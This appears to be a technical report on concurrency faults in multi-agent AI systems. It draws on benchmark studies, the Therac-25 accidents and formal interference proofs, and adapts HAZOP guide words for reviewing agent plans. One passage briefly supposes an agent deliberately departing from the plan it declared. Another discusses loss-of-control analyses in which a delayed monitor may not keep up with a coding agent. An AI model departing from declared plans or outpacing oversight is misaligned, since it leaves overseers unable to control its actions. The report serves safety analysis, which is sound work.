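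Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable state, and they accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk. By that standard, Silo-Bench is a weak example. But their model also treats an agent's mailbox as shared state, since other agents can add messages to it. An agent that answers before the last message arrives has therefore acted on a stale reading. This definition is so broad that almost any failure to wait for a message counts as a concurrency fault, even if the model failed to identify the message as necessary.

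The arithmetic is also flawed. Yang and colleagues add the two Silo-Bench rates and report that together they account for 67.1% of failures. But both rates are shares of all the classified runs (about 301), of which 153 succeeded, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. At least one of the problems occurred in 135 runs, or 45% of the total. An agent can submit too soon and still be right, so some of the 135 may have succeeded, and the share of the 148 unsuccessful runs with at least one problem lies between 61% and 91%. The true share could therefore be higher than 67.1%, but it still wouldn't explain why the runs failed.

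Yang and colleagues also cite a coordination cost of up to 100% in Silo-Bench as a penalty of concurrency. Liu and colleagues calculate this cost by comparing a team with a single agent that has all the data:

cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate).

On the hardest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 26.7% of the time when given the amount of data meant for 50 agents. A team of 50 never succeeded, a 100% loss relative to the single agent. But the team's members worked at the same time and none of them started with all the data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from timing.

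The MAST category is broader still. According to Lyu and colleagues, it includes agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other, which fits the concurrency explanation. But it also includes agents that fail to ask for clarification, withhold information, or act against their own stated reasoning, all of which can happen while nothing else is running. The 36.9% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the concurrency faults in this category than to an estimate of them.

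Experiments that change how agents share state give better evidence. Yang and colleagues cite a study of the coding system CAID, where agents scored 63.3% when each had an isolated copy of the code and the system checked changes as it merged them. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%. This suggests sharing a workspace lowered the team's score by several points, although the checks at merging could account for part of the difference.

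Yang and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks cannot separate failures of concurrency from failures of ability. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) proposes a way to record the missing information. It represents each of 1,902 runs by coding agents as a network in which every message, file read and file write has a timestamp. Researchers could use such records to count how often one agent changed a file that another had read and was still relying on, but they would have to judge separately which of those changes mattered.

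### Group orders and unread messages

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested directly whether timing caused one kind of failure. They gave each person in a group of 4, 8 or 16 their own agent and had the agents arrange something together, such as a food order with a spending cap or a shared booking. In each of 25 scenarios, one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The agents could edit the shared cart or booking and send one another direct messages. The researchers then checked whether the final order honoured the request.

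The four models tested were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. In 94 to 99% of completed team runs, depending on the model, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. It was in that agent's context when the order went through in only 47 to 67% of runs, so many agents ordered before reading it. The final order met the request in 56 to 68% of cases when the request was in context, and in 19 to 36% when it was not.

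This difference alone doesn't show that unread messages caused the failures, since a disorderly run might both delay messages and produce a bad order. Paliskara and colleagues therefore reran failed runs from the Claude teams with various changes. The table gives the percentage of reruns in which the team honoured the request.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
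| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No agent can place the order while it has unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same block, plus notes on items and confirmation from their owners | 78.9 | 72.0 |

Results varied so much between runs that Opus 5 succeeded on almost half of its earlier failures when they were rerun without changes. Making agents read their messages before ordering raised the share of failed runs that succeeded by a further 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, perhaps because the lead could also order without reading its messages.

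In Lamport's terms, the block ensures that receiving any waiting message happens before placing the order. It does not cover a message sent a moment later. It may matter that software enforced the block. In a separate test, written rules told agents not to check out early or override one another, and the Claude teams improved but still performed well below a single agent serving the whole group.

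Even with the block, 27% of the Opus 5 reruns and 38% of the Sonnet 5 reruns failed. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that contradicted the request, such as removing the item somebody had asked for. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish how many of the bad orders these edits caused.

Their other experiments had more failures unrelated to timing. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment on a full calendar. Among patients who gave the relevant facts over several calls, when an Opus 5 team missed a deadline, the acting agent already had every fact at its last action in 57% of cases. It often failed because it chose a later day instead of moving a routine patient. Clearer booking instructions raised the team's success across all patients from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent handling everyone.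 In another experiment, agents shared a computing budget. Two-thirds of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen, and a better order of steps can't help agents that never act.

### Coding teams and simultaneous starts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents building a text-based game. Each agent had its own virtual machine but shared a code repository and a forum with its team. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main version of the code.

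Over 12 hours, a team of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests, and a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980. The agents merged few of these pull requests. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The repository detected the conflicts instead of letting one change silently replace another, so the wasted work was at least visible.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, merged most of their pull requests, but their agents hardly worked on one another's files. As in the canary case, separate files prevent agents from overwriting each other but not from relying on outdated readings. Anthropic measured sharing by how much of an agent's files other agents had written, so reading another agent's file and building on it without editing it would not affect the measure. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model tested whose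 agents shared many files and still merged most of their work.

Copies of the same model can also collide because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

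Copies of one model that start together may also read the same files and try to change them within seconds of each other. The chance of a collision can then be much higher than the earlier formula for the window predicts.

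## Why reviewing each sequence separately misses these failures

In the canary incident, each agent's plan was sound on its own, so a reviewer reading either one would have had no reason to reject it. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to prove parallel programs correct. In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, Owicki and Gries (1976) divide the proof into two parts. The first shows that each process does its job when it runs alone. The second shows that the processes are "interference-free", meaning that no step of one process can invalidate a condition that another relies on between its own steps. Reviewing each agent's sequence separately covers only the first part.

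### Two safe plans that fail together

Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer records, one in an eastern data centre and one in a western one, and at least one copy must survive. Two agents, one for each data centre, have instructions to save space there.

| | East agent | West agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Confirm that the western copy exists | Confirm that the eastern copy exists |
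| Step 2 | Delete the eastern copy | Delete the western copy |
| Relied on between the steps | The western copy exists | The eastern copy exists |

If either agent runs alone, one copy remains. If one agent finishes before the other starts, the second finds a copy missing and stops. But if both agents check before either deletes, both checks succeed and the company loses its records. The two checks and two deletions can occur in six orders, and four of them destroy both copies.

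Owicki and Gries test each assumption *P* of one process against each step *T* of another:

{*P* and pre(*T*)} *T* {*P*}

pre(*T*) is whatever must be true before *T* runs. The formula means that if *P* and pre(*T*) both hold before *T* runs, *P* still holds afterward. In the example, *P* is "the western copy exists", *T* is the West agent's deletion, and pre(*T*) is "the eastern copy exists". Both statements can be true at once, and the deletion makes *P* false, so the plans interfere. Owicki and Gries apply the same test to the result each process should leave behind.

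The guide word "late" might help a reviewer come close to finding this fault. If the East agent deletes its copy long after the check, the western copy could be gone by then. But the step that deletes the western copy is an ordinary one in the other plan, so a reviewer looking only at the East agent's plan might reasonably record that the deviation has no credible cause.

Two agents can use the same state without interfering. Owicki and Gries point out that the statement *x* ≥ *y* stays true when *x* increases, while *x* = *y* does not. Similarly, an agent that needs at least ten free servers can tolerate another agent adding one.

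A failed test can also mean that the reviewer has assumed more than the plan needs. In one example, a number starts at 0, one process adds 1 and another adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. If the reviewer assumes that the number is 0 when the first process runs, the second process can break that assumption. But the first process works equally well if the number is 2, so the reviewer can assume only that it is 0 or 2, which the second process preserves. The first process then leaves 1 or 3 and the second leaves 2 or 3, so the result after both have run must be 3.

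### Counting the orderings

Before this method, programmers often reasoned informally about what would happen if one process did this and then another did that. Owicki and Gries considered this risky because it is too easy to miss a case. The number of cases grows very quickly.

With *n* agents and *k* steps each, there are *nk* steps, which could be arranged in (*nk*)! ways if any order were possible. But each agent's own steps must stay in order, and only one of their *k*! arrangements does that. Dividing by *k*! once for each agent gives

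number of orderings = (*nk*)! ÷ (*k*!)^*n*.

The table applies this to agents with five steps each. Its last column counts the tests in Owicki and Gries's method. Each agent has six statements, one before each step and one about its final result, and each statement must stay true through all five steps of every other agent.

| Agents | Orderings | Time to review them at one minute each | Interference tests |
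|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 252 | About 4 hours | 60 |
| 3 | 756,756 | About 17 months | 180 |
| 4 | About 11.7 billion | About 22,000 years | 360 |

At the same pace, a reviewer could finish the 360 tests for four agents in six hours. The method doesn't require listing orderings because it compares steps with written assumptions, but someone must first write those assumptions correctly.

The formula applies to indivisible steps and agents that never wait for one another. A step such as "delete 40 volumes" makes many separate changes, so the actual number of orderings can be much higher. Locks and messages that make one agent wait for another reduce that number.

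### Why most orderings can be skipped

A reviewer doesn't need to examine every ordering, because many differ only in the order of unrelated steps. If one agent reads a calendar and another edits an invoice, it doesn't matter which goes first.

Real faults also tend to involve few steps. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs, 31 of them deadlocks, from four large open-source programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of operations that would reliably trigger it when run in a particular order.

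| Finding | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Involved at most two threads (parallel sequences of instructions) | 101 of 105 |
| Could be triggered by ordering at most four operations | 97 of 105 |
| Involved only one variable, excluding deadlocks | 49 of 74 |

Some of these programs ran hundreds of threads, but most threads interacted closely with only a few others. The bugs usually required only two threads. They appeared more often under heavy use because the bad order of those threads' steps became more likely.

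If the same were true of agents, a reviewer could take four agents with five steps each and check them two at a time. That gives six pairs with 252 orderings each, or 1,512 orderings instead of 11.7 billion. With longer plans, even one pair has too many orderings to review in full: two agents with 100 steps each have about 9 × 10^58. If the reviewer considered only four steps at a time, with at least one from each agent, there would be about 276 million orderings, still too many for a person to check, though a program might be able to.

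The 25 bugs that involved several variables suggest that reviewing each file or setting separately can miss failures. In one Mozilla bug, three variables held a piece of text, the starting point of a section within it, and the section's length. One thread changed the text and later updated the other two. If a second thread read all three in between, it could look beyond the end of the text and crash, although reading any one of them alone would have been harmless.

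### Testing with known odds

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) uses the fact that most bugs need few ordering constraints. It defines a bug's depth as the smallest number of constraints sufficient to trigger it. Losing both copies of the customer records has a depth of two because the East agent must check before the West agent deletes, and the West agent must check before the East agent deletes.

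Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing, runs a program repeatedly while controlling which thread goes next:

1. It gives each thread a random priority.
2. At each step, it runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
3. To find bugs of depth *d*, it picks *d* − 1 random points in the run. At each point, it drops the current thread's priority below those of the others.

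In a program with *n* threads and at most *K* steps in total, each run finds a given bug of depth *d* with a probability of at least

1 ÷ (*n* × *K*^(*d* − 1)).

For depth one, it is enough for the thread whose step must come last to have the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Each further constraint may require a priority change at exactly the right step, which multiplies the probability by 1/*K*.

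For the customer records, *n* is 2 and *K* is 4, so the guaranteed minimum chance is one in eight. The actual chance is one in four, because the fault occurs if the scheduler interrupts either agent between its check and its deletion.

The formula gives these odds for four threads with five steps each:

| Depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
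| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 80 | 239 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,600 | 4,792 |

Choosing a thread at random before every step can be much less effective than probabilistic concurrency testing. If a bug appears only when one of two threads takes 20 steps before the other starts, a coin toss at each step would produce that order less than once in a million runs. Probabilistic concurrency testing would produce it about half the time.

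Burckhardt and colleagues found all the known bugs in six test programs and two that earlier research had missed. They also found one new bug each in the Mozilla and Internet Explorer browsers.

### What carries over to agents

These studies support starting with pairs of agents and small groups of related steps. Plans are still worth reviewing together even when the number of possible orderings is huge.

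The percentages may not hold for agents. Lu and colleagues selected bugs with clear reports and known fixes, and warn against generalising to all concurrent programs. They counted individual memory operations, whereas a single tool call can search thousands of files. Agents may also interact with more partners than threads do. In the group-order experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, up to 16 agents shared one cart or booking. Two of the bugs in the study by Lu and colleagues depended on events outside the program, including one that appeared only when another program changed the same file. Such outside changes are routine for agents.

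The guarantee of probabilistic concurrency testing has stricter conditions. The tester must supply inputs that can expose the bug, control the order of every thread, and run the same program each time. In a simulated environment, a tester could delay one agent's tool calls until another had acted, but nobody can control the timing of customers or a live website this way. A model can also choose different steps for the same task, so the steps that caused a fault may not recur in the next run. Somebody must also recognise the failure, and in the canary incident both agents reported success.

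### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) describe how a timing fault led to two of the accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. The operator moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed the return key until the cursor was back at the bottom of the screen. The display showed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, so the operator resumed the treatment. Later simulations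 suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. On 11 April, the same operator corrected the same mistake for another patient, with the same result, and both patients died.

The machine's software ran several concurrent tasks that communicated through shared variables. One task stored what the operator typed. Another used the stored mode to position a turntable, and a third used it to choose the beam's operating parameters and set its magnets, which took about eight seconds.

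| Operator | Task setting the beam | Task positioning the turntable |
|---|---|---|
| Enters X-ray mode and reaches the bottom of the screen | Reads the mode and starts setting the magnets | Uses the X-ray position |
| Changes the mode to electron and returns to the bottom within eight seconds | Continues with the X-ray parameters | Changes to the electron position |
| Sees "beam ready" and starts the treatment | Has finished without detecting the change | Is in the electron position |

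The software was supposed to check for edits while it set the magnets, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. It also recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, but not whether it was still there. The task setting the beam relied on the mode staying the same, but the task handling the keyboard changed it, which Owicki and Gries call interference.

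Ordinary use and testing had not revealed the danger. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years. After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested it for a day but couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and the centre put it back into service four days before the second accident. Leveson and Turner report that the centre's physicist and the operator then worked out how to trigger the fault. The physicist needed practice to type fast enough, and an engineer at the manufacturer could reproduce the error only after the physicist explained that speed mattered.

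The manufacturer had completed a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes. It explicitly left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and attributed errors during execution to faulty hardware and random electrical or radiation effects. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justifying the figure. The analysis did not cover failures in which the computer worked as built but ran its tasks in an unlucky order.

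The operator's procedure was to enter the prescription, correct it, return to the bottom of the screen and start the beam, and each step was allowed. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to compare the correction with the eight-second setup running inside the machine at the same time. This case was not a HAZOP, so it doesn't show what a HAZOP team would have found.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. At a training centre in Chicago, new students made unusual edits that blew fuses up to three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. Nobody was hurt, because separate hardware stopped the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it appeared did not make the Therac-25 safe, and that the whole system must remain safe even when its software contains errors. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective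 written 30 years later, Leveson adds that software now often controls the hardware backups too.

### Further limits with agent plans

Owicki and Gries could compare every step with every assumption because they had the complete text of each program. An agent chooses many steps while it works. The East agent might find the data centre fuller than expected and decide to delete an archive that its original plan didn't include. A review done before the run covers that deletion only if the reviewer anticipated it. Otherwise, the deletion goes unreviewed unless the agent must submit its revised plan.

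Reviewers also struggle to list what an agent relies on. It may search a whole folder, read dozens of files and base its next action on one line from an earlier result, while its plan might say only "update the configuration". Lilienthal and Hong's automatic monitor caught just 25% of the risky sequences in its reference set, partly because tool descriptions don't supply the missing detail. A reviewer who records too few reads will miss interference. Recording every file the agent opened would catch more, but most of the warnings would probably concern files that didn't affect the decision.

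Step lengths also vary. Owicki and Gries assume nothing about the relative speed of processes, so a proof that two processes are interference-free holds however long each step takes. A reviewer who approves two plans because one "normally finishes first" has no such guarantee, because a busy server could slow one agent's model enough to reverse the order.

A fault may not recur when the task is repeated, as the unchanged reruns in the group-order experiments showed. A successful rerun after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

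The HAZOP format adds another limit, because a worksheet row usually combines one guide word with one step and assumes that everything else goes to plan. Five timing and order words applied to five steps give 25 possible deviations for each plan. Pairing every deviation in one plan with every deviation in the other would give 625 combinations, but would still miss the loss of the customer records. In that case, both agents follow their plans exactly and at an ordinary speed, and neither step is early, late or out of sequence within its own plan. The damage comes from two normal events happening close together, so a search for departures from either plan would not find it.

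### How well reviewers find concurrency faults

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested 14 language models as reviewers of short programs in the language C. One part of the test used 100 programs, half of which contained a data race. In a data race, two threads can access the same memory location at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and the accesses are not all indivisible. Each model judged every program four times. This selection shows the range of results, in percent:

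| Model | Races detected | Race-free programs correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 99.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0 | 97.0 |

The best models are evidently good at finding data races in a short program when they have all the code and a precise question. Some of the others did much worse on longer programs. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, Qwen3-32B's detection rate fell from 49.5% to 15.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B found no races, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every one. The percentages imply that only eight of these programs had races, so small differences between models mean little.

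Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the mistakes. In 51% of the missed races, the reviewing model overlooked the case that would trigger the fault. In 35%, it identified the problem but dismissed it, often by arguing that the program would behave well in practice. A HAZOP team can make the same error by recording a deviation and then dismissing it as too unlikely to matter.

A model that scored perfectly on this test could still approve the plans for the two copies. The agents delete different objects, and each check and each deletion could be indivisible, so there would be no data race. The failure comes from the gap between the check and the deletion, and from a rule about both copies that neither plan has to mention.

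Language models can also help find subtler faults when given a formal method. In *Mizzle* (2026), researchers gave an agent a logic for proving that concurrent programs contain bugs and asked it to search Saturn, an open-source library of data structures that several threads can use at once. The agent found and certified two previously unknown bugs. The researchers caution that they did not measure how good models are at finding bugs. The agent also worked from exact code rather than an informal plan.

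Diagnosing faults in a running system is harder. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at one company. Five depended on concurrency, and the agent's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. In one of these, part of the message-sending software was waiting for a database lock that it held itself. The agent's first repair released the lock earlier, but the failures continued until its third attempt. Of the three incidents that didn't depend on concurrency, the agent correctly diagnosed two straight away, and its first repair of the third dealt with the symptom but not the cause.

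Pinto attributes most of the difficulty to missing information. The agent could read all the code and work out what could happen, but it couldn't see which locks the live database held when the failure occurred. In four of the five incidents it also made a reasoning error. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Although the company's tests covered 84% of the lines of code and a second developer had to approve every change, several unsuccessful repairs reached production.

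Known faults are also harder to reproduce when they involve timing. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce known security flaws in the Linux operating system. The agents succeeded less than half as often with race conditions as with other flaws.

There is less evidence about human reviewers. *Distributed Desk Checking* extends desk checking, in which people work through code by hand, to parallel programs. Reviewers follow guidelines to choose the orderings and states most likely to reveal errors early. The researchers report that the technique found errors effectively in industrial trials. This supports giving people a few well-chosen orderings to review, although the trials involved reading code rather than agent plans.

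None of these studies tests a procedural HAZOP of agent plans. No one appears to have measured how many concurrency faults a team would find with the usual guide words, or with guide words adapted for several agents.

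## Extending the guide words to concurrent plans: a worked review

A reviewer can find a fault like the loss of both customer records only by comparing steps in different plans, and the usual worksheet has no place for that comparison. Engineers have already adapted HAZOP from pipes and vessels to software whose parts exchange messages, and their methods supply some of what a review of several agents needs.

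### Guide words for messages

John McDermid and David Pumfrey proposed one adaptation in 1994, later named SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999) describes the finished method. Analysts apply five guide words to each flow of information between the parts of a system, treating every transmission as the delivery of one piece of information with a particular value at a particular time. This table adds examples for agents.

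| Guide word | Meaning | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The message never arrives | The approval request does not reach the owner |
| Commission | A message arrives when none was due | A retry sends a second payment request |
| Early | The message arrives sooner than intended | A deletion request arrives while the backup is running |
| Late | The message arrives later than intended | A cancellation arrives after the deletion |
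| Value | The message has the wrong content | An approval names the wrong volume |

"Commission" covers unwanted repetition, which IEC's words for time and order leave out. "Early" and "late" are also broader than in IEC's guide, because they can refer to other events in the system as well as to the clock.

The effect of lateness depends on how the parts communicate. Pumfrey distinguishes "channels" from "pools". With a channel, the reader cannot continue until the writer delivers, so a late message causes a delay. With a pool, the reader can look at any time and gets whatever the writer stored last, so if the writer is late, the reader carries on with old data. An agent waiting for a tool result is using something like a channel, and an agent opening a shared file is using something like a pool. A reviewer who looks only for delays will miss a late update to a shared file, because the agent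 reading it does not wait.

One SHARD trial resembled a review of two agents. A frigate had missile launchers at opposite ends, and if both fired at once, the missiles' paths could cross above the ship. The launchers' controllers exchanged a series of messages to prevent this, and had a second data link in case the first failed. In a one-day introductory meeting, the team quickly singled out the backup link and the way the two controllers switched to it. The company's engineers already suspected both areas, which is encouraging, although the test was not blind.

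The team also debated how to record messages that came in the wrong order. Pumfrey notes that any wrong order can be described as a combination of omissions and commissions. If the intended order is A, B, C, D and the actual order is A, B, D, C, C is missing from third place and D appears there instead, though it is more natural to say that D came early. Both descriptions depend on an intended order, but nobody has specified one for the storage agent's deletion and the repair agent's attachment.

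Guidance for the wider industry developed at the same time. *System Safety* (Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur, 1999) covers HAZOP for software, and the British defence guidance *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000) covers similar material. Both discuss attributes, the properties of a component or flow to which a team applies the guide words. The defence guidance also has a section on interpreting each combination of attribute and guide word. A table in the 2001 edition of IEC's guide gives meanings for electronic signals. "More" can mean that data passes at a higher rate than intended, "part of" that a signal is incomplete, and "before" that a signal arrives too soon within a sequence.

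The same table gives "simultaneous execution of another operation/step" as one meaning of "as well as" in the process industry, so the standard guide words already include a prompt about concurrency. But the prompt doesn't specify which other step to consider. IEC also warns that HAZOP examines parts individually, so a hazard that involves several parts may need another technique.

*The application of HAZOP studies to integrated requirements models for control systems* combined HAZOP with the Calculus of Communicating Systems, a mathematical theory of processes that run at the same time and exchange messages. More recently, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the description that the team reviews included the data and control flows between functions.

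### Keeping the list short

Adding a guide word for every way that agents can collide would be a mistake. SHARD began with a table of specialised guide words for each combination of data type and communication method. In a trial on an aircraft system, a team of five agreed on the analysis of only seven flows in two days. Confusing diagrams and missing information caused much of the delay, but the team also kept revising the table and found that it hindered more than it helped. Pumfrey replaced it with a few general guide words that people could interpret for each flow. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) similarly warns that too many deviations cause a combinatorial explosion.

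Pumfrey also changed the order of the analysis. Analysts who started with a system's inputs had to trace every deviation forward, including many that turned out to be harmless. SHARD starts with the outputs and works backwards, because software can cause harm only through its outputs. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's plan can start with the steps that are hardest to undo. In the storage plan, the reviewer would start with the deletion and ask what must be true for it to be safe.

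There is some evidence that the method is worth its cost. In another trial, analysts found a problem that the project's developers discovered only when they tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than 4% of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey cautions that this one discovery distorts the figure, and that SHARD normally costs about as much as comparable methods.

### Timing prompts in hazard analyses of AI

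Several recent hazard analyses of AI systems use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which can be people or programs, and list the commands each one gives. They then ask whether a command could cause harm in four situations:

- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it;
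- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a similar checklist, with help from GPT-4o, on an application that recommends hiking trails. The prompts about timing led them to two hazards. Developers might upgrade the underlying language model before analysing the effects, or leave a poor version in place too long.

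In Mylius (2025), *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the same prompts produced hazards such as a human check that happens only after the action has run. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. It found hazards including a report sent while validation errors were unresolved and rules that changed between runs.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that delays can make a valid safeguard ineffective, and questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as especially difficult,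 because people and AI systems can act at very different speeds.

These analyses suggest that timing prompts help people think of plausible hazards. They are worked examples, so they don't show how many real faults the prompts would catch or miss.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned hazards into rules that software could enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. One hazard is that people don't hear about a changed meeting, so the agent must email every attendee once after each update to an event. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their framework with a program that searches all sequences up to a set length. The program found leaks of private information only when the rules were not in force.

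A rule of this kind covers the order of one agent's calls. Suppose a second agent moves the same meeting after the first agent has updated the calendar but before it has sent its emails. The first agent follows the rule and still tells everyone the wrong time. To find this hazard, a reviewer has to ask what another agent might do between the two calls.

### Naming the reference event

"Early" and "late" are incomplete until the reviewer names the event that a step is early or late for. A volume can be deleted on schedule but too early, because its backup hasn't finished, and also too late, because the list of unused volumes is out of date. The questions below cover five reference events.

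| Reference event | If the step comes before it | If the step comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| A clock time | Is anything the step needs not yet available? | Has a deadline, lease or retry key expired? |
| Completion of the agent's own earlier step | Is the earlier work still queued or running? | Does the earlier result still hold? |
| Another agent's step | Will the other agent undo it or act on outdated information? | Has the other agent changed anything this step relies on? |
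| A change in the world | Will the change make the result wrong or harmful? | Will the agent learn of the change before it acts? |
| The approval | Can the step run without approval? | Does the approval still fit what the step will do? |

These questions treat each event as a single moment, but a step has a beginning and an end, and some hazards involve a stretch of time. Three more prompts cover those hazards.

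| Prompt | Meaning | Question |
|---|---|---|
| During | A change happens while a step is running | What if the step is half done? |
| Between | A change happens after a check and before the action that relies on it | What if the check is no longer true? |
| Too long | A step outlasts something it relies on | What expires first? |

The guide words for clock time and order come from IEC, those for timing relative to other events come from SHARD, and the prompt about duration comes from STPA. "Between" restates Owicki and Gries's interference test in plain language. The list of five reference events, the use of "during" and "between" as guide words, and the procedure that follows are this report's synthesis. Nobody has tested the combination on real agent plans.

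### What a plan has to declare

Reviewers can answer these questions only if the plan supplies the facts. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence on industrial batch processes requires a sequence of operations that specifies every step and defines the state of the process at each one. A SHARD analyst likewise records what a message contains, how it travels, how often it is sent and how much delay is acceptable.

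Agent plans usually contain much less. The storage plan has the steps "start a backup of each" and "delete the volumes". A reviewer would need at least the following, filled in here for those two steps with invented time limits and retry rules.

| Declaration | Start the backups | Delete the volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The list of unused volumes and the data on each one | The list of unused volumes and the owner's approval |
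| Changes | The store of backups | The volumes and everything on them |
| Finished when | Every job has the status "completed" | The storage service no longer lists the volumes |
| Relies on | Nobody writes to a volume during copying | Every volume is still unused and has a completed backup |
| How long that holds | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time limit | One hour for each job | One day after approval |
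| If no reply arrives | Look up the job, then repeat with the same key | Look up the volume, then repeat for the same volume number |
| How to undo it | Delete the backup | Restore the backup, without any later changes |

Filling in the form reveals two gaps before the reviewer considers a second agent. The deletion step relies on every volume still being unused, but it reads only the old list. It also relies on the backups being complete, but it doesn't read their status.

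Tools could supply some of these declarations automatically. Labels in the Model Context Protocol are minimal and optional, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool carry a label stating whether it can read, write or execute. Such a label would show that the deletion tool can make changes, but the plan would still have to name the volumes. Language models can help draft the declarations, but Feng and colleagues found that the models can miss dependencies, so people need to check the drafts.

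Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent. Declarations can supply that intent for an ordinary task, such as cutting a storage bill, but they offer little protection when an agent deliberately departs from what it declared or cannot say in advance what it will need to read.

### Bernstein's conditions

Comparing every step of one plan with every step of another produces many pairs, most of them harmless. Arthur Bernstein published a test in 1966 that can remove most of the harmless ones. Let *R*₁ and *W*₁ be the read set and write set of one step, and *R*₂ and *W*₂ those of another. Two steps that run one right after the other can be swapped safely if

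*R*₁ ∩ *W*₂ = ∅, *W*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = ∅ and *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ = ∅.

∩ means "what the two sets have in common", and ∅ is the empty set. In words, neither step changes anything that the other reads or changes, so each step does the same thing in either order. The final state is also the same, because the two steps never change the same object.

If the declarations are complete and every pair of steps from different agents passes, the agents cannot interfere with one another. We can reorder any interleaving by swapping neighbouring steps from different agents until each agent's steps are together. No swap changes the result, so the interleaved run has the same outcome as running the agents one at a time, however many agents there are.

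A pair can fail the test and still be safe. The two additions in Owicki and Gries's example fail, yet the total is the same in either order. A bigger concern is that a conflicting pair can pass because its declarations are incomplete. In the canary incident, for example, the test would miss a conflict if the declarations left out the list of deployments.

With *n* agents and *k* steps each, the number of pairs across agents is

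*k*² × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

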